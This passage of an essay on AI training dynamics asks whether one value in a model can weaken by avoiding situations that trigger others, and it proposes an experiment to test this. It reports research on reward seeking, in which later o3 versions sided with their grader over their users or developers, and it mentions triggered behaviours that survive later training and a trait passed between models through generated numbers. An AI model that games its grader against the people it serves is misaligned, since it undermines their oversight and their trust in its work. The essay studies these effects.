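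Still, complete avoidance is difficult at this scale. If a model opened the untidy file in only one of every 10,000 attempts, it would open it 10,000 times in a run of 100 million attempts. An avoided habit would have far fewer opportunities than its rivals, but a few good results could bring it back.

After training, a model's choices of situation usually have no effect on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In August 2025, Anthropic allowed two of its Claude models to end conversations in its chat app as a last resort when a user was persistently abusive. A model that ends a conversation avoids whatever the rest of it would have triggered, so some behaviours appear less often. But the next conversation starts with the same weights, so the stored strength of the model's values has not changed. It could change only if the company trained the model on conversations from which it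 had removed some situations.

Companies have begun to connect use and training more closely. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese article on how far away self-improving AI is, reports a podcast discussion between AI researchers in which Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten gave the example of Cursor's coding model, Composer. According to O'Neill, Cursor tests a new version every five hours, releases it if it has improved, and discards it if not. With a cycle that short, a choice the model makes in the morning could affect its weights by the evening.

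### Traits that work in many environments

A general strategy can grow stronger than specialised ones even if the model chooses none of its tasks. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research predict this from their framework for measuring training pressures. For a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments. Their main example is reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high grade and then does it.

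Part of the reason is that a behaviour gains in proportion to both its share of the attempts and its average advantage, in Geodesic's models and in Reflection's account of training Beam. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training consists of 1,000 attempts, that a specialised habit appears in half of the attempts at one kind of task, and that a general habit appears in 5% of all attempts.

| | 10 kinds of task | 100 kinds of task |
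|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each kind | 100 | 10 |
| Attempts that use one specialised habit | 50 | 5 |
| Attempts that use the general habit | 50 | 50 |

If both habits have the same average advantage, they gain equally when there are 10 kinds of task. With 100 kinds, the general habit gains ten times as much as any specialised one, provided that what it learns from one kind carries over to the others. In *Physics of RL*, the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor each time can offset each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start.

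A planning value would gain from variety in the same way. As developers add more kinds of situations to training, each specialised habit is triggered in a smaller share of them, while a value that is active in every situation doesn't need to choose where the agent goes. So if researchers saw general strategies replace specialised ones during training, they couldn't conclude that the cause was starvation, in which one value steers the agent away from situations that trigger the others.

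Evidence that training produces such a general strategy is mixed. Because a model can behave well for the wrong reasons, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this using published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or o3's run may have been unusual, but two models aren't enough to tell.

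### What networks forget

The argument's last step was that regularisation might remove what a network doesn't use during training. In the reinforcement learning of large models, regularisation is probably much too weak to do this. With a learning rate of one millionth, which is common, and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks every parameter by one part in ten million. An unused parameter would lose 0.1% of its size after 10,000 steps and take almost seven million steps to halve. This decay is a hundred times slower than the decay assumed for the woman's pull towards candy. Weight decay also shrinks the parameters behind the planning value at the same rate.

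New learning can do much more damage by overwriting old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much a network forgets depends on how developers train it. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated abilities. For the same improvement on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier abilities.

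The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from those it gave before training. The measure was KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same. Reinforcement learning tends to keep it small because the model generates answers it is already fairly likely to give, and training strengthens the ones that work. Training on example answers written by somebody else can move the model further, since those answers may be equally correct but very unlike anything it would have produced.

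The researchers tested this explanation on a toy network that labelled pictures of digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different ways of labelling were perfect. They worked out which of these was closest to the network's original behaviour and trained the network to imitate it. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original behaviour therefore protected the old abilities, and reinforcement learning was one way to stay close.

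In the same year, Howard Chen and colleagues similarly found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This held in two families of language models, on tasks involving instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They traced the difference to training on the model's own answers, rather than to reinforcement learning's penalties or its calculation of advantage. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically changed only 5% to 30% of a language model's parameters and left the rest almost unchanged.

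O'Neill's account differs in part. According to 张, he said that supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and a stronger model corrects them, both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. He said reinforcement learning did better but also puts little new knowledge into the model. If he is right about distillation, using the model's own answers isn't always enough to protect old abilities. But he said this on a podcast without giving measurements, and the published experiments mostly involved shorter series of updates than he had in mind.

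This makes starvation less likely to reduce a value's stored strength in an AI system. The argument requires on-policy learning, because otherwise the agent's choices wouldn't affect its training data, but on-policy learning causes the least forgetting. Training should change a planner very little if it already succeeds at the tasks it chooses, so such a planner should forget least of all. Supervised fine-tuning is more likely to weaken an unused value, but developers choose the examples for it, so the weakening wouldn't be caused by another of the model's values.

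Most of these experiments measured abilities, however, and a value might fade differently. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) examines a trait closer to a value, in three lines of language models that began with a model trained on text about owls. Later models in each line learned from numbers that earlier ones had generated, and the owl trait passed down with the numbers. A keyword search detected the trait in 56% of answers in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. A probe of the models' internal activity still registered it at 47% to 58% of its original level, depending on the layer, so the trait had faded more in the models' answers than inside them.

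This resembles the difference between expression and stored strength, but a probe doesn't measure how strongly a trait would influence behaviour if triggered. The trait also had to survive being copied into new models, which is harder than surviving disuse in a single model. Some behaviours that researchers tied to a trigger have survived later training in which the trigger never appeared.

Learning in other situations may weaken a value more than decay does. In OpenAI's experiment, the small share of data about beneficial traits improved the model's behaviour well beyond the situations in that data. Practice in one situation could similarly weaken a value whose triggers the agent avoids, as refusing biscuits might weaken the woman's pull towards candy. But avoiding the triggers wouldn't be enough to weaken the value in this way.

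### An experiment that would detect it

Nobody appears to have observed the whole sequence of foresight, avoidance and weakening in an AI system. One reader of Pope and Turner's essay asked whether anybody had seen shards steer behaviour away from situations that activate opposing shards, but the replies did not address the question.

A commenter on another shard theory post proposed a game that would test part of this idea. An agent first learns that jumping high earns reward. Then green potions appear that make it jump less high but multiply its reward, so drinking them increases its total reward. The commenter guessed that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, because it would already have a strong tendency to avoid anything that lowered its jumps. The commenter had not yet run the experiment when someone later asked for the result.

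The same idea can also cover weakening. Suppose an agent trains for a long time on delivering parcels in an office building, earning one point for each. Then a pinball machine appears opposite one of the building's two lifts. Playing it also earns points but uses up time. At this stage the experimenters assign the lifts at random, so the agent learns where each one leads and develops a habit of playing when it sees the machine. The rewards for a working day are as follows.

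| | Parcels | Points from pinball | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lift | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pinball lift, walks past the machine | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pinball lift, plays | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Next, the experimenters let the agent choose its lift for the first time. An agent that only pursues reward should take the pinball lift. An agent that plans for parcels and foresees that it would play pinball should take the quiet lift, giving up a point. Its first choices matter most, since training can't yet have rewarded it for choosing either lift.

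Two checks would show whether an agent avoids the pinball lift because it foresees its own habit of playing. First, agents that never learned to play pinball should have no preference between the lifts. Second, the experimenters could copy an agent that avoids the pinball lift and suppress the copy's response to pinball, as Turner's group suppressed the response to cheese. The copy should then stop avoiding that lift, provided its planning takes account of the change.

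Many agents would probably fail at this point. A simple learner that has ridden both lifts will have learned that the pinball lift leads to more reward, so it will take that lift. This would suggest that it had no value for parcels separate from its estimate of reward, and there would be no starvation to study. The experimenters would divide copies of each agent that avoids the machine into four groups and train them for a longer period.

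| Group | Who chooses the lift | Do the weights change? | Pull of pinball if starvation weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | The agent | Yes | Falls |
| Assigned | Chance, half the days each | Yes | Stays about the same |
| Matched | The experimenters, copying the free agent's choices | Yes | Falls as much as in the free group |
| Frozen | The agent | No | Stays the same |

The assigned group shows what happens to the habit when the agent keeps meeting the machine. The matched group is based on Krueger and colleagues' idea of swapping environments, since each of its agents faces the situations that another agent chose. If the habit fades as much in the matched group as in the free agent, the lack of visits to the machine is enough to explain the change. If it fades only in the free agent, something about choosing must matter, perhaps because planning a route around the machine is practice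 at not playing.

Every thousand updates, the experimenters would copy each agent, freeze the copy and put it in front of the machine. How often the copy played with no parcels left to deliver would measure the stored strength of the habit, and how often it played with parcels waiting would measure the habit's influence relative to delivering them. The experimenters would delete the copies afterwards, so the tests wouldn't reinforce the habit in the original agents. They would also train some copies on pinball again. A copy that relearned the habit much faster than a new agent learned it would have kept part of it, just as rats that needed fewer tones to lose their fear a second time had kept part of what they learned the first time.

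The result will depend on how often the agent explores. If it takes a random lift on one day in fifty, it will meet the pinball machine on about one day in a hundred, play, earn an extra point and perhaps return the next day. The experimenters should therefore vary the exploration rate, as well as the weight decay and how similar the agent's other work is to pinball. They would need to train many agents separately, because agents that start out identical can learn different behavior from small samples.

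A language model could do the same job in a text version of the building, writing out its reasoning before it chose a lift. If it wrote that the pinball machine would distract it, the experimenters could delete that sentence and let the model continue. If the model then rode with the pinball machine much more often, that sentence had been keeping it away. If it still took the quiet lift, something else would have caused the avoidance.
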